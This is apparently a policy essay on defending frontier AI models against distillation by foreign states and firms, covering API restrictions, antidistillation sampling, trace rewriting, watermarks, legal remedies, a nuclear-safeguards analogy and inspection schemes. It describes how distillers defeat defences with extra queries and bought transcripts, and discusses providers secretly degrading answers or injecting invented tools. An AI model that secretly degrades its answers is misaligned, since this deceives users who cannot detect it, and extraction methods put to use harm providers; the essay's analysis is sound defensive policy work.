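With many APIs, the customer's software resends the whole conversation with each new message, so it can alter earlier parts. Anthropic says distillers often do this to get Claude to reveal its reasoning. With Claude Fable 5.1, the company introduced "preserved thinking", which stops new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that precede Claude's reasoning in a multi-turn conversation.

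Someone typing into a chatbot would never notice this restriction, but it would affect some lawful software. For example, a hospital's program might delete a patient's name from earlier messages once the name was no longer needed. Under preserved thinking, the program would probably have to start a new conversation. That seems tolerable, and a supply agreement could include the rule before the hospital wrote its software.

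A provider can also send requests it suspects are for distillation to a weaker model, which still gives the user a competent answer. Anthropic does this when it visibly redirects such requests from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8.

Switching a distiller from Fable to Opus 4.8 gives only partial protection, because the distiller can still train on the weaker model's answers. Zhipu deliberately targeted Opus 4.8 in a campaign to extract its reasoning.

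A wrong switch would hurt a recipient state more than an ordinary customer, because the supplied model is already behind. Suppose the supplied model is 9 months old and the fallback is 6 months older. If the detector flagged a ministry by mistake, the ministry would be working with a 15-month-old model, hardly better than the 16-month-old student in the earlier example. If that happened often, the state would have a practical reason to train the student.

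### Changing the words of the answer

Other measures, some already in use, alter the text itself. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, showed that the API could silently add descriptions of invented tools to a session. A developer that trained on records of such sessions would presumably teach its model to use tools that don't exist.

The best-known research method is antidistillation sampling, which Savani and co-authors introduced in 2025. It tries to produce answers that remain useful to a reader but make a student worse. Like the fingerprint that Xu and colleagues designed, it uses a small proxy model in place of the unknown student. Before the teacher writes each token, the method estimates how much harm each possible token would do to the proxy if the proxy trained on it. It then shifts the teacher's choice towards the harmful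 ones. In symbols, the teacher writes token $y$ with probability

$$p_\lambda(y) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\log p_T(y)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\Delta(y)\right)$$

Here $p_T(y)$ is the teacher's normal probability for the token $y$, given the text so far, and $\tau$ is the temperature. $\Delta(y)$ is the estimated harm, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. At $\lambda = 0$ the teacher samples as usual.

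Harm means a rise in the proxy's loss on a set of test problems. Working it out exactly would require a separate training calculation for every token in the vocabulary, so the method uses a shortcut:

$$\Delta(y) \approx \frac{\log p_{\phi+\epsilon g}(y) - \log p_{\phi}(y)}{\epsilon}$$

The proxy's weights are $\phi$, and $g$ is the direction in which changing them raises the loss fastest. Moving the weights a small distance $\epsilon$ along $g$ produces a slightly damaged copy of the proxy. If the damaged copy gives a token a higher probability than the original does, $\Delta(y)$ is positive, and training on that token pushes the proxy towards the damaged copy.

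Suppose the teacher would choose between three words with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, at a temperature of 1, and that $\lambda\Delta$ is −0.3 for the first, +0.4 for the second and 0 for the third. The new probabilities are about 45%, 45% and 10%, so the teacher's second choice is now as likely as its first. One such change is usually harmless, but the teacher makes more mistakes over hundreds of tokens of mathematics. In the range where the teacher still solved at least 70% of a set of school mathematics problems, Libon and colleagues estimated that a loss of accuracy of roughly 40% for the student came with a loss of roughly 20% for the teacher, which few customers would accept.

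### Rewriting the reasoning

A newer approach edits the teacher's reasoning traces without changing the teacher itself. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had a second model rewrite each trace before the customer received it. The rewritten trace had to keep the correct answer and still make sense, so that a distiller couldn't easily recognise and discard the bad examples.

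The most effective version automatically searched for the best rewriting instruction. A model proposed several instructions, and the researchers scored each by training proxy students on the rewritten traces and measuring how far the students' accuracy fell. The model then used the scores to propose better instructions. This worked considerably better than calculating small changes to the text.

The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and the rewriter was OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. The students had between 1 and 3 billion parameters. On two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, students trained on the rewritten traces scored below 20%. Their scores were up to 61.3% lower than those of students trained on the original traces. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH.

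Rewriting improved the teacher's answers, but the improvement probably wouldn't carry over to a frontier provider. It happened because the rewriter, which had about 17 times as many parameters as the teacher, corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. A provider whose teacher is its best model has no stronger model to correct it. The more useful result is that rewriting doesn't have to make the final answers worse, whereas antidistillation sampling did.

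Rewriting also takes time and computing power, because the second model has to read a whole trace and write it out again. The user waits longer, and the provider pays for the extra text. Makers of image generators have a similar problem. Wang and colleagues found that methods that compute a separate protective change for each image added between 4.5 seconds and two minutes. Their own method trains the change into the generator, which removes the delay.

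Ma and colleagues tested two countermeasures a distiller might try, and both left the student even weaker. Stronger students also lost more accuracy than weaker ones, which is encouraging for providers. But the experiments covered only fine-tuning on the teacher's text. A developer that follows fine-tuning with large-scale reinforcement learning might undo some of the damage, because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers.

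The same rewriting process can plant a watermark by teaching the student to associate a secret phrase with a secret reply. Ma and colleagues put the phrase and reply into 10% of the traces. With 20 test questions, they detected the watermark in 99% to 100% of trials on each of three students. The false alarm rate was 2% for the largest student and zero for the other two, and the teacher's accuracy didn't fall. The trials used different questions but the same few students, so they are weaker evidence about unfamiliar models than the hundred separate students that Xu and colleagues trained.

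Rewriting reasoning traces is only useful if the provider shows them, and most commercial providers have chosen to hide them. In a supply agreement, rewriting would most likely be used for a recipient that insists on full traces, but it suits such recipients least. A court that asked for the model's reasoning would receive a version that another model had rewritten to be poor training data. The final answer might be correct and every sentence plausible, but the trace would no longer record how the supplied model reached its decision.

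### How strong a distiller the tests assume

Most of these defences have appeared effective against a distiller who makes little effort. In the usual test, the distiller sends each prompt once and trains on whatever comes back. Libon and colleagues object that such results don't show whether a defence would work against a more determined distiller. They want researchers to state, for every test, a query budget (the total number of requests), a data budget (the number of different prompts), and which inputs the API accepts and which outputs it returns.

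A distiller with 5,000 prompts and 10,000 requests, for example, can ask for a second answer wherever the first was poor. Libon and colleagues applied this reasoning to antidistillation sampling, using the same 5,231 mathematics problems, teacher and student as the original experiments. They tried five strengths of the sampling method, all weak enough that the teacher kept at least 70% accuracy. "Full recovery" in the table means that the student did as well as one trained on unaltered answers.

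| What the distiller can do | Effect on the student |
|---|---|
| Send each prompt once and use the answers as they arrive | About 40% less accurate, in the original results |
| Also process the answers on its own computers | Clearly better than in the original results, and better than with no distillation |
| Also send at least twice as many requests as it has prompts | Almost full recovery at the three weakest strengths |
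| Send as many requests as a lawful user would need for correct answers | Near-complete recovery at the higher strengths |
| Send extra requests and use one more input feature, which some APIs offer | Almost full recovery at all five strengths |

The fourth row is the most awkward for a provider, because a defence that makes the teacher wrong more often also makes lawful users ask again. Suppose each attempt has a 70% chance of being right. A user then needs an average of 1/0.7, or about 1.4, requests for each correct answer, or about 7,500 requests for 5,231 problems. The provider has to allow that many or its customers can't work, and a distiller can use the same allowance, which has to grow as the defence gets stronger.

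Libon and colleagues tested one defence on small models and school mathematics, so their results don't show that every defence that alters text fails. They didn't test trace rewriting, which they list among the defences tested only against the weaker kind of distiller. They also cite Allouah and colleagues, who found such defences much less effective against a student that adapts to them. Elsewhere in AI security, stronger attackers have repeatedly broken defences that passed their first tests, so some scepticism about the early results is reasonable.

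A recipient state would be about as strong a distiller as these tests could assume. At the invented figure of 10 million requests a day, it would send about 1,900 times as many requests in a day as Libon and colleagues had prompts. The provider couldn't reduce the number of requests or prompts much without breaking its guarantee, because both come from ordinary government work. The agreement can still settle what the API accepts and returns, so for a negotiator the choice of outputs matters much more than how cleverly the text is altered.

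### Secretly worse answers

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI advised AI companies to "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts", so that the companies behind these attempts gain less from them. The Next Web reports that the agencies want providers to tell legitimate researchers about the changes, but not suspected distillers. Three months earlier, Anthropic had apologised for secretly altering answers from Fable 5.

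There is a sensible argument for altering answers secretly. A distiller that hits a visible block knows at once that it needs another account, and the agencies say in their advisory that Chinese companies switch routes automatically when a provider blocks them. A bad answer that looks normal wastes the distiller's money and may spoil its dataset. But the agencies also say that these companies run sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. So the distillers might notice the altered answers, while an ordinary business that the provider had flagged by mistake would not.

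The Next Web objects that every false positive is a customer who gets worse answers and has no way to know. The number of false positives depends on how sure the provider must be before it acts. The advisory's summary refers to "suspected" attempts, while *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the advice as covering "high-confidence" malicious requests. In the earlier example, acting on every flagged account would have affected 99,900 innocent accounts, while acting only on linked groups with several flags would have affected about 100.

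Secretly degrading a model's answers raises issues of fairness and product quality for commercial customers, but in a supply agreement it would undermine the central exchange. The recipient gives up frontier development in return for a particular model, and a model that the provider can secretly make worse is different and less valuable. If the agreement promised access and didn't mention alteration, secret degradation would break that promise, even if the provider honestly suspected distillation. A provider with good evidence could still respond, but only in a way that the recipient could see and contest.

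The agreement could instead give the provider an explicit right to alter answers in secret. Using that right would not be a breach, but the guarantee would be weaker. All models make mistakes, so a health ministry that received a wrong dosage calculation couldn't tell whether the provider had caused it. It would have to check important answers more carefully or keep a second model for comparison. It would also trust the supply less, which could encourage the distillation the measure is meant to prevent.

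Testing would only partly solve this problem. Suppose the supplied model normally answers 90% of a set of questions correctly. By the usual statistical standards, comparing two samples of about 60 questions each would probably reveal a fall to 70%, but detecting a fall to 88% would take about 3,800 questions per sample. A government or a distiller could therefore detect heavy interference fairly easily, but light interference could go unnoticed for a long time. Sending thousands of difficult test questions also looks like distillation, so the test might trigger the altered answers and make the service seem worse than it is in daily use.

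### Would disclosed limits do as well?

Most anti-distillation measures don't need to be secret. Withholding token probabilities, summarising reasoning and locking earlier messages all still work when the provider announces them, because they apply to every user and a distiller can't avoid them by looking innocent. Secrecy helps only with measures aimed at suspected distillers, who can learn from a visible response what to avoid.

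Secretly altering a model's outputs would add little protection against a recipient state. It would miss ordinary requests whose answers the state saves for training, and it would sometimes affect harmless work, such as an overnight translation job. It might still catch requests beyond ordinary use, such as bulk grading, but the provider could simply ask the government to explain those.

An agreement could disclose that the provider switches suspected distillation requests to an older model, and require it to mark every answer affected. The detector's exact rules could stay confidential, while an independent body could read the log and reverse mistakes. The recipient might learn some of the triggers by trial and error. That would harm the provider, but probably less than giving a government reason to doubt every answer it receives.

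Disclosure would also make the terms of the agreement clearer. A state that knows it will get summaries and no token probabilities can decide whether the offer is worth the promise it would make. It may ask for a newer model or more computing capacity in return.

### Transcripts bought from other people

Measures applied only to suspicious users can't protect conversations the provider had no reason to question. A developer that buys saved transcripts, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, gets full-quality answers that Claude gave to other people. By the time the developer trains on them, the provider can no longer switch the model or alter the text.

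Measures that apply to every customer still help against someone who buys transcripts, because a transcript contains only what the customer received. If customers get only summaries of the model's reasoning, so does the buyer. This is another reason to prefer such measures to secretly altering outputs.

Bought transcripts could also let a recipient state avoid the supply lag, because the sellers may have conversations with much newer models than the one the state is allowed to use. In the earlier example, distilling a 9-month-old teacher left the state with a domestic lag of 16 months. If it could train on transcripts from the provider's current best model, and they were as good as a dataset it had collected itself, the 9 months of supply lag would be eliminated. The domestic lag would then be 7 months, which would put the state's own student ahead of the supplied model.

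The real gain would probably be smaller. The buyer can't choose the questions, the conversations may be repetitive or mislabelled, and the provider may not have released its best model to the public. But changing the supplied model's outputs wouldn't prevent such purchases, because the conversations come from the provider's other customers. To limit them, the provider would have to stop applications and resellers around the world from saving and selling those customers' conversations.

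## What can contracts, law and agreement terms prevent?

AI companies already forbid customers to distil their models into rivals. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* bar customers from building competing products, including by training competing AI models, and from reselling the service without approval. OpenAI's *Business Terms* ban "model extraction or stealing attacks" and the use of outputs to develop models that compete with OpenAI's. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* also bar consumers from extracting outputs automatically or bypassing rate limits.

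These terms leave some distillation lawful. A 2025 copy of OpenAI's services agreement lifts the ban for "a Permitted Exception". OpenAI has used that term for cases where customers train tools that sort or label data for their own use, or fine-tune OpenAI's models on its platform. The word "compete" is also open to argument. If a government ran a student model only in its own ministries, its lawyers could argue that the model did not compete with anyone. The provider could reply that it did, because the ministries had stopped buying the provider's service.

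### Enforcing the terms

A contract binds only the people who accept it. A developer that buys saved transcripts from a data vendor may never have agreed to the provider's terms, and one that uses a proxy service may have a contract only with the reseller. Even if the provider can identify the developer, winning a lawsuit in the United States may achieve little, because Chinese courts have rarely enforced American judgments. Arbitration awards are easier to enforce abroad, since China and most other countries have joined the 1958 New York Convention, which requires courts to enforce foreign awards with limited exceptions. OpenAI's consumer terms require arbitration and apply California law, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Terms of Use*.

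Copyright law gives providers little help. US law protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Even if some output qualifies, the provider has usually assigned its rights to the customer. Anthropic's terms do this, as ConductAtlas' *Provision record* shows, and so do OpenAI's. Copyright law can also weaken a contract claim. In 2024 a federal judge in California relied on it when dismissing claims by the social network X against a company that had copied public posts. Those posts were written by X's users, so a court might treat paid answers from a model differently.

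Trade-secret law protects a model's weights and perhaps its hidden reasoning, but an answer is hard to call secret once the provider has sent it to a customer. US federal law also allows reverse engineering. A provider's best argument is probably that a campaign's scale and deception make it improper. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), an appeals court held that using a bot to collect a huge number of insurance quotes could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* still describes the status of extracted model outputs as a novel question.

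The same article suggests that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, may fit better when a distiller uses false credentials to get past access controls. But the Supreme Court narrowed that law in 2021, and breaking a website's terms alone is now unlikely to be a crime. Indictments would also be hard to enforce against people in China.

These legal theories depend heavily on deception, and a recipient state would not need to lie about its identity. States also have some immunity from lawsuits in foreign courts, though usually not for commercial dealings. The provider would therefore have to rely on the text of the agreement.

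### The US government's response

In NSTM-4, a memorandum of 23 April 2026, Kratsios accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. He promised that the administration would share information with US AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The Next Web describes the memorandum as a policy statement that came with no sanctions. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, argues that the memorandum needs specific accountability mechanisms and a policy on the link between distillation and access to chips.

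Even sharing information about distillers has been difficult, because companies are unsure what US antitrust law lets them tell competitors, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The author's organisation has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for a statement like the one they issued in 2014, which reassured companies that they could exchange information about cyberattacks.

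President Trump followed with a binding order to federal agencies, which Caixin Global dates to 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies to protect the companies' technology from threats including distillation. The partnerships may include joint security tests, help with vetting staff and shared threat intelligence, but the order contains no penalties for distillers.

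The main bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), was introduced on 15 April. It would require the State Department to assess within 180 days which foreign entities had carried out "model extraction attacks" and to publish their names for up to five years. Officials would vote on adding certain attackers to the Entity List, a Commerce Department register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive US technology, and the president could freeze attackers' US assets. In the version introduced, a vote is required only for attacks made after the first assessment, so the campaigns that prompted the bill wouldn't trigger it.

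The bill defines an extraction attack as unauthorised querying of a model to train or improve another, if the person doing it evades access controls, uses false credentials, or breaks terms that specifically prohibit such training. The last condition requires no deception, so a recipient state could meet it just by breaking the provider's terms. The bill treats any foreign person who makes such an attack as an "entity of concern", even in a friendly country, but it exempts training that the model's owner allows. A supply agreement would therefore need to override the provider's standard terms. Otherwise the provider could change the terms on its website and turn a practice that the recipient had thought lawful into an extraction attack.

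The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group, endorsed the bill in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). But on 15 November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging the government to pass it. A milder bipartisan bill from October would have NIST, the federal standards agency, write guidance on countering distillation attacks, according to Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026).

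The US administration has held back from using the Entity List. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but in June 2026 officials were delaying the listings to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (Global Times, 2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused the US of abusing such measures to suppress Chinese companies. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that, as of mid-October, the US had still listed no company over distillation.

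As of early December, the US appears not to have sanctioned or listed anyone for distillation itself. On 24 November the Commerce Department added Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex and six companies linked to the data-centre operator Megaspeed to its export blacklist, but the reason was suspected diversion of AI chips to China (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*, 2026). Alibaba denies that Apex diverted chips and plans to contest the listing (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*, 2026).

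A listing might not have stopped much distillation. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, yet Anthropic attributes 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to the company over 17 days in mid-2026. The list restricts what American suppliers may send a company, but Zhipu could still reach Claude through proxies. Just Security reports that listed Chinese companies have also created unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks.

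### Objections to a broad law

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes broad restrictions. He called Chinese open models such as Kimi "excellent" and said the US should embrace them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *As Washington panics about Chinese AI*). Two days later, he promoted an open letter from Nvidia that recommends "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful extraction. The letter eventually had 235 signatories, including OpenAI (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Its call for targeted remedies is consistent with OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek to a House committee in February.

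The critics cited in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, object specifically to the House bill's use of terms of service. They argue that these private contracts are a poor basis for federal sanctions because they differ between companies and can change often. The critics would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction of a model's abilities. They also want explicit protection for open-source work and safety research, and a public summary of the evidence against each company on the attackers list, because the bill could otherwise let AI companies' own accusations serve as proof.

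The bill does pose a risk to research. Kaunismaa and colleagues had to train models on a safeguarded model's outputs to measure how much dangerous ability could pass through harmless answers. Foreign researchers who repeated this work on a closed US model without permission could fall under the bill's definition. Requiring fraud, as the critics propose, would protect them but make the law useless against a recipient state that distils under its own name.

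Just Security supports the bill and sees its optional sanctions as a strength, because a president can offer to withhold them in exchange for better conduct. It also acknowledges that listing would burden US cloud companies with screening and that full sanctions could cause trouble for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. Discretion is useful for pressing a rival, but a state deciding whether to close its laboratories would want to know in advance what would make it lose access.

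### India's "peaceful" explosion

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later named CIRUS. India promised to use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes, and the US supplied heavy water for it under a similar promise. The agreement provided for no regular inspections, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which now carries them out, didn't yet exist.

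A reactor turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium. To extract the plutonium, a state must reprocess the used fuel by dissolving it and separating the elements chemically. India built its own reprocessing plant, and on 18 May 1974 it exploded a device made with plutonium from CIRUS. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied that it had broken its promise. The claim was more plausible then because the US and the Soviet Union were studying nuclear explosives for digging canals and extracting gas. Canada had warned India in 1971 that it would regard any explosion as a violation, but India did not accept that reading. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation after the test and ended it in 1976.

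The term "competing model" in a supply agreement could be disputed as "peaceful" was after India's 1974 nuclear test. A recipient could say that its student model was for hospitals, for research, or only a precaution against losing access. If the provider objected years later, each side could honestly believe that it had kept to the agreement.

The main nuclear exporters began meeting in London in 1975 and published common rules in 1978. Recipients had to promise explicitly not to make nuclear explosives for any purpose, and suppliers agreed to be cautious about exporting reprocessing technology. From 1992, the exporters also generally required recipients without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their nuclear activities, including those that used nothing from abroad.

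The US put tighter conditions into law in 1978. Its cooperation agreements, known as 123 agreements after a section of the Atomic Energy Act, generally require American consent before a partner reprocesses fuel that the US supplied or that was used in a US-supplied reactor. If a partner without nuclear weapons explodes a nuclear device, the US can demand the return of the material and equipment it supplied. The US can also give consent to reprocess in advance, as it did for a long-term Japanese programme in 1988. The United Arab Emirates promised in 2009 not to reprocess at all.

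A similar rule would fit distillation fairly well. Storing the supplied model's answers is like storing used fuel, which a state may do for ordinary reasons. Training on them is like reprocessing, because it turns a by-product of lawful use into something the state can use independently. An agreement could let the recipient keep the answers but require the supplier's consent before training on them, with consent given in advance for harmless categories of training.

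### Why answers are harder to control than plutonium

IAEA inspectors can measure plutonium, and they treat 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, but no such quantity exists for text. A provider might know that it had sent a state 64 billion tokens, but it couldn't tell how many copies existed or which answers were useful for training. At about four bytes per token, that text would take up 256 gigabytes, which fits on one portable drive. A thousand reasoning traces, about the number used for s1, would take up only 20 megabytes at 5,000 tokens each.

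A right of return would therefore give the US little protection. If the US took back a shipment of fuel, the partner would no longer have it, but a recipient that handed over its saved answers could keep copies, and no inspector could confirm that it had deleted them all.

Fine-tuning, the step that needs consent, is also easier to hide than reprocessing. Reprocessing requires a heavily shielded plant and releases radioactive gases that can reveal it, while fine-tuning runs on the same chips as other computing. The run of about 19,000 chip-hours described earlier would take 19 H100s around six weeks. A state could do that in one room of a data centre, and a chip inventory might miss it if the inventory were designed to find installations of thousands of chips. The reinforcement learning that follows needs more hardware and is somewhat easier to find.

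However, a recipient's saved answers may lose value quickly, whereas plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a small stockpile is as dangerous after a decade as on the day a state separates it. Answers saved from a two-year-old model may be worth less than what anyone can get from a free one. If a provider could delay a breakout for two years, much of the archive might be obsolete before the recipient used it.

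### What the ban would have to cover

A ban only on "copying" the supplied model would leave out several methods that developers use. The text would need to cover training on the model's answers or traces, using its judgements as rewards or to choose training data, and training in environments it wrote. It would have to apply whether or not the student model competed with the provider's products. It would also have to cover outputs of the provider's other models, or the recipient could buy transcripts from newer ones.

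Exceptions should be as specific as the ban. It seems safe to exempt tools that only sort or label text, small models that translate between named languages, and customised versions of the supplied model that stay on the provider's computers. Safety researchers could have a licence to train student models in isolation and then delete them. For anything else, the recipient could ask the provider for consent, and the provider would have to reply by a deadline so that it couldn't block a project by ignoring the request.

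An exemption for small training runs would have to depend on what the finished model can do and which base model it started from, rather than on compute alone. Fine-tuning the reasoning model s1 took about seven chip-hours, or roughly 10^19 FLOP at the speed assumed earlier. Training a 100-million-parameter text classifier on 17 billion tokens takes about the same, so a compute limit low enough to catch s1 would also catch the classifier.

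AI-written text is so common on the public web that a total ban on training on it would put every developer in the country in violation. But if the agreement exempted all public text, officials could post the supplied model's answers on a website, then collect them and train on them. The exemption would have to exclude text that the recipient's own institutions had published for that purpose, and enforcing this exclusion would sometimes require evidence of intent.

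Helping engineers write training software is the hardest use of a supplied model to prohibit. A ban on all AI research assistance could make ordinary programming a violation. A narrower ban might forbid using the model on projects to build a renounced capability, but inspectors could check compliance only if they had already found such a project.

### Who would have to keep the promise

Governments sign treaties, but those who might distil include companies, universities, military institutes and individuals. The Chinese documents that Reuters reviewed for AsiaOne came from several kinds of institution, so a promise covering only the leading developers would leave out many potential distillers. The recipient state would need a domestic law applying the ban to everyone under its jurisdiction, including foreign companies' local branches, and to any company that a covered body controlled.

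Resellers need particular attention in a supply agreement, which could require them to register and to record who their customers are. The agreement could also adapt the U.S. House of Representatives' bill's definition of a "fraudulent account network provider" as a foreign entity that knowingly supplies accounts so that others can evade a provider's location limits. The bill exempts services that disguise a user's location so that people in a country of concern can use the internet for free expression. An agreement would probably need a similar exemption, especially if the recipient's government censors the internet.

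A state with 50 million users can't promise that none of them will fine-tune a model on their own chat history, but it can promise that its own agencies won't and that it will investigate and punish private violations. If the agreement kept these duties separate, one student's project wouldn't put the whole country in breach. The separation would also tempt a dishonest government to distil through a university or a friendly company and then blame that institution. To discourage this, the agreement could treat work that a ministry funded or directed as the ministry's own.

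The provider's side has a similar problem if a private company owns the supplied model. The US government can order an American company to stop serving foreigners, as it did in June 2026, but it would find it harder to keep a promise that the company will continue serving them. The company might retire the model, raise its price or go bankrupt. The government would need a contract that still bound the company if its terms changed, or a law requiring it to continue the service, and preferably a second company able to take over.

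### Inspections and proof

Inspectors can't tell from usage records what the recipient did with the answers, so they would also need to examine its models and computers. The recipient could declare its data centres and every model it trained above an agreed size, and record the base model, training data and computing time for each model. Inspectors could then check the declarations against power bills, chip purchases and the models themselves.

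Surprise visits alone would be a weak safeguard. If inspectors visited the right data centre on four random days a year and fine-tuning took one day, the chance of a visit coinciding with it would be about 1%. If the state also did reinforcement learning and the whole project took 30 days, the chance would still be only about 29%. Inspectors would therefore rely mainly on finding records and saved copies of models left behind. A state could wipe its machines between visits, but it would at least have to explain why.

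The inspectors would also need a standard of proof, and the standards in existing law vary widely. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department can add a company to the Entity List when it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company threatens US interests, while criminal courts require much stronger proof. For a supply agreement, it makes sense to set a low standard for opening an inquiry and a high one for cutting off a country.

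Suppose the inspectors start with a 10% suspicion that a recipient is distilling. They then get a result, perhaps from a watermark test, that is 20 times as likely if the suspicion is correct. The probability rises to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 20}{0.1 \times 20 + 0.9 \times 1} \approx 69\%$$

This evidence is good grounds for an inspection, but a cut-off based on it would be wrong about three times in ten. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the probability to about 98%. A second watermark test of the same model wouldn't be independent enough to count for much, but unexplained computing time or testimony from an engineer might be.

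### The judge and the penalties

The provider should not decide whether the recipient is guilty, because it could use an accusation to win a trade dispute or weaken a competitor. The IAEA's board can refer nuclear violations to the UN Security Council, but the US and China, the most likely providers, both have vetoes there. The Council could therefore act against most recipients but never against either provider. A fairer judge would be a panel whose members both sides chose before any dispute arose. Its technical staff could read the evidence without passing it to the provider.

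The panel would have to decide cases faster than international tribunals, which can take years, because a provider can block an account in seconds. The provider could be allowed to slow down suspect accounts for, say, 14 days, after which it would have to restore them unless the panel agreed to continue the restriction.

Penalties could then rise with the seriousness of the violation and the strength of the evidence. One possible scale would be:

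| Finding | Who decides | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained bulk requests from some accounts | Provider, subject to quick review | Throttle those accounts and ask for an explanation |
| A private firm trained a student model without consent | Panel's technical staff | The state closes the project and the firm loses access |
| The government refuses records or an inspection | Panel | Limit bulk access, or delay the next model |
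| A state agency trained a prohibited model | Panel, on strong evidence | Suspend the agency, inspect its computers and remove the model |
| The state is building a renounced capability | Panel, on the strongest evidence | Suspend national access in stages |

Just Security recommends a similar progression for US sanctions on Chinese developers, from export limits to frozen assets, with clear conditions for lifting each sanction. The article argues that starting with the harshest penalty would waste leverage and invite retaliation, such as Chinese limits on critical mineral exports. A recipient state would usually have less to retaliate with, but it could resume the development it had given up.

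The most severe penalties should also spare services that lives depend on. The House bill exempts food, medicine and humanitarian aid from its sanctions. A supply agreement could keep hospitals and emergency services connected after a suspension, through accounts with usage limits too low for collecting much training data.

### A guarantee that can be withdrawn

The provider's power to cut off access is its strongest means of enforcing the ban on distillation. It is also one of the recipient's best reasons to reject the deal, because the provider might cut off access wrongfully or for political reasons. If the chance of such a cut-off were 5% a year, the chance of at least one in ten years would be about 40%. At 1% a year, it would be just under 10%. By the time it lost access, the recipient might have closed its laboratories and lost the people who could restart them.

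The US government won't accept this kind of dependence for its own armed forces. Under NSPM-11, White House policy is to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that US personnel rely on for their missions, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Other governments may well want the same protection for their tax offices and hospitals, but they wouldn't have it under a supply agreement that gives the supplier an ordinary right of suspension.

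India's experience with nuclear fuel shows what can happen when a supplier changes its conditions. Under a 1963 agreement, the US was to supply enriched uranium for the Tarapur power station for thirty years. The 1978 law made exports conditional on inspections of all a recipient's nuclear facilities. India refused, and American deliveries ended within a few years. India regarded this as a breach of contract and had another reason to distrust foreign guarantees. France took over the supply in 1982, and the US lost much of its influence over the power station.

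When the two countries signed a new agreement in 2008, India got unusually detailed protection against fuel interruptions. The US agreed to support an Indian fuel reserve and, if supplies still failed, to join India in asking other suppliers to restore them.

An AI agreement could also include a reserve. A neutral custodian could keep an encrypted copy of the supplied model in the recipient's country and run it on sealed machines if the panel found that the provider had wrongly cut off access. This would protect the recipient from a sudden loss of service but would not give it newer models. The provider would have to accept a greater risk of someone stealing the weights, which would be worse than distillation.

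A less risky protection for the provider to offer would be a notice period, during which it had to continue the service even after the panel ruled against the recipient. At the hypothetical rate of 10 million requests a day, 90 days' notice would let a guilty state collect another 900 million answers. But a state that had used the model for several years would already have billions, and more answers from the same model would add little. Continuing ordinary government use during the notice period would therefore harm the provider less than it seems, provided that the provider could stop bulk grading and other suspicious work at once.

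## Should providers lengthen the lag to compensate?

A provider worried about distillation could supply an older model, so that whatever the recipient copies is older too. A longer lag requires no detector or inspectors, and a distiller can't remove it by cleaning the data, but it gives every lawful user a worse model. How much it protects the provider's lead depends on what else the recipient can get, which at the end of 2026 includes free models three or four months behind the best.

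### A simple model of the lag

The following model is only an illustration, made up to show how the quantities fit together. It puts the earlier sum for the domestic lag into symbols, all in months: the supply lag $L$, the time to distil $d$ and the student's shortfall $m$. It adds $H$, the domestic lag the state would have without distillation. The state's domestic lag is then

$$D = \min(H,\; L + d + m)$$

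Distillation shortens a recipient state's lag only if the supplied model's age ($L$), the training time ($d$) and the extra lag from imperfect copying ($m$) add up to less than the lag the state would have by itself ($H$). The evidence for $d$, $m$ and $H$ is thin, so the values here are assumptions. If $L$ is 6 months, $d$ and $m$ are 3 months each, and $H$ is 24 months, distillation cuts the state's domestic lag from 24 months to 12.

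If the provider wants to keep the domestic lag at $T$ months or more, it needs

$$L \geq T - d - m$$

For a target of 18 months, $L$ must be at least 12, twice the original supply lag. Each extra month of protection makes every ministry and hospital wait another month for access. Once $L$ reaches 18, a longer lag adds no protection, because a distilled model would be no better than what the state could build without a teacher.

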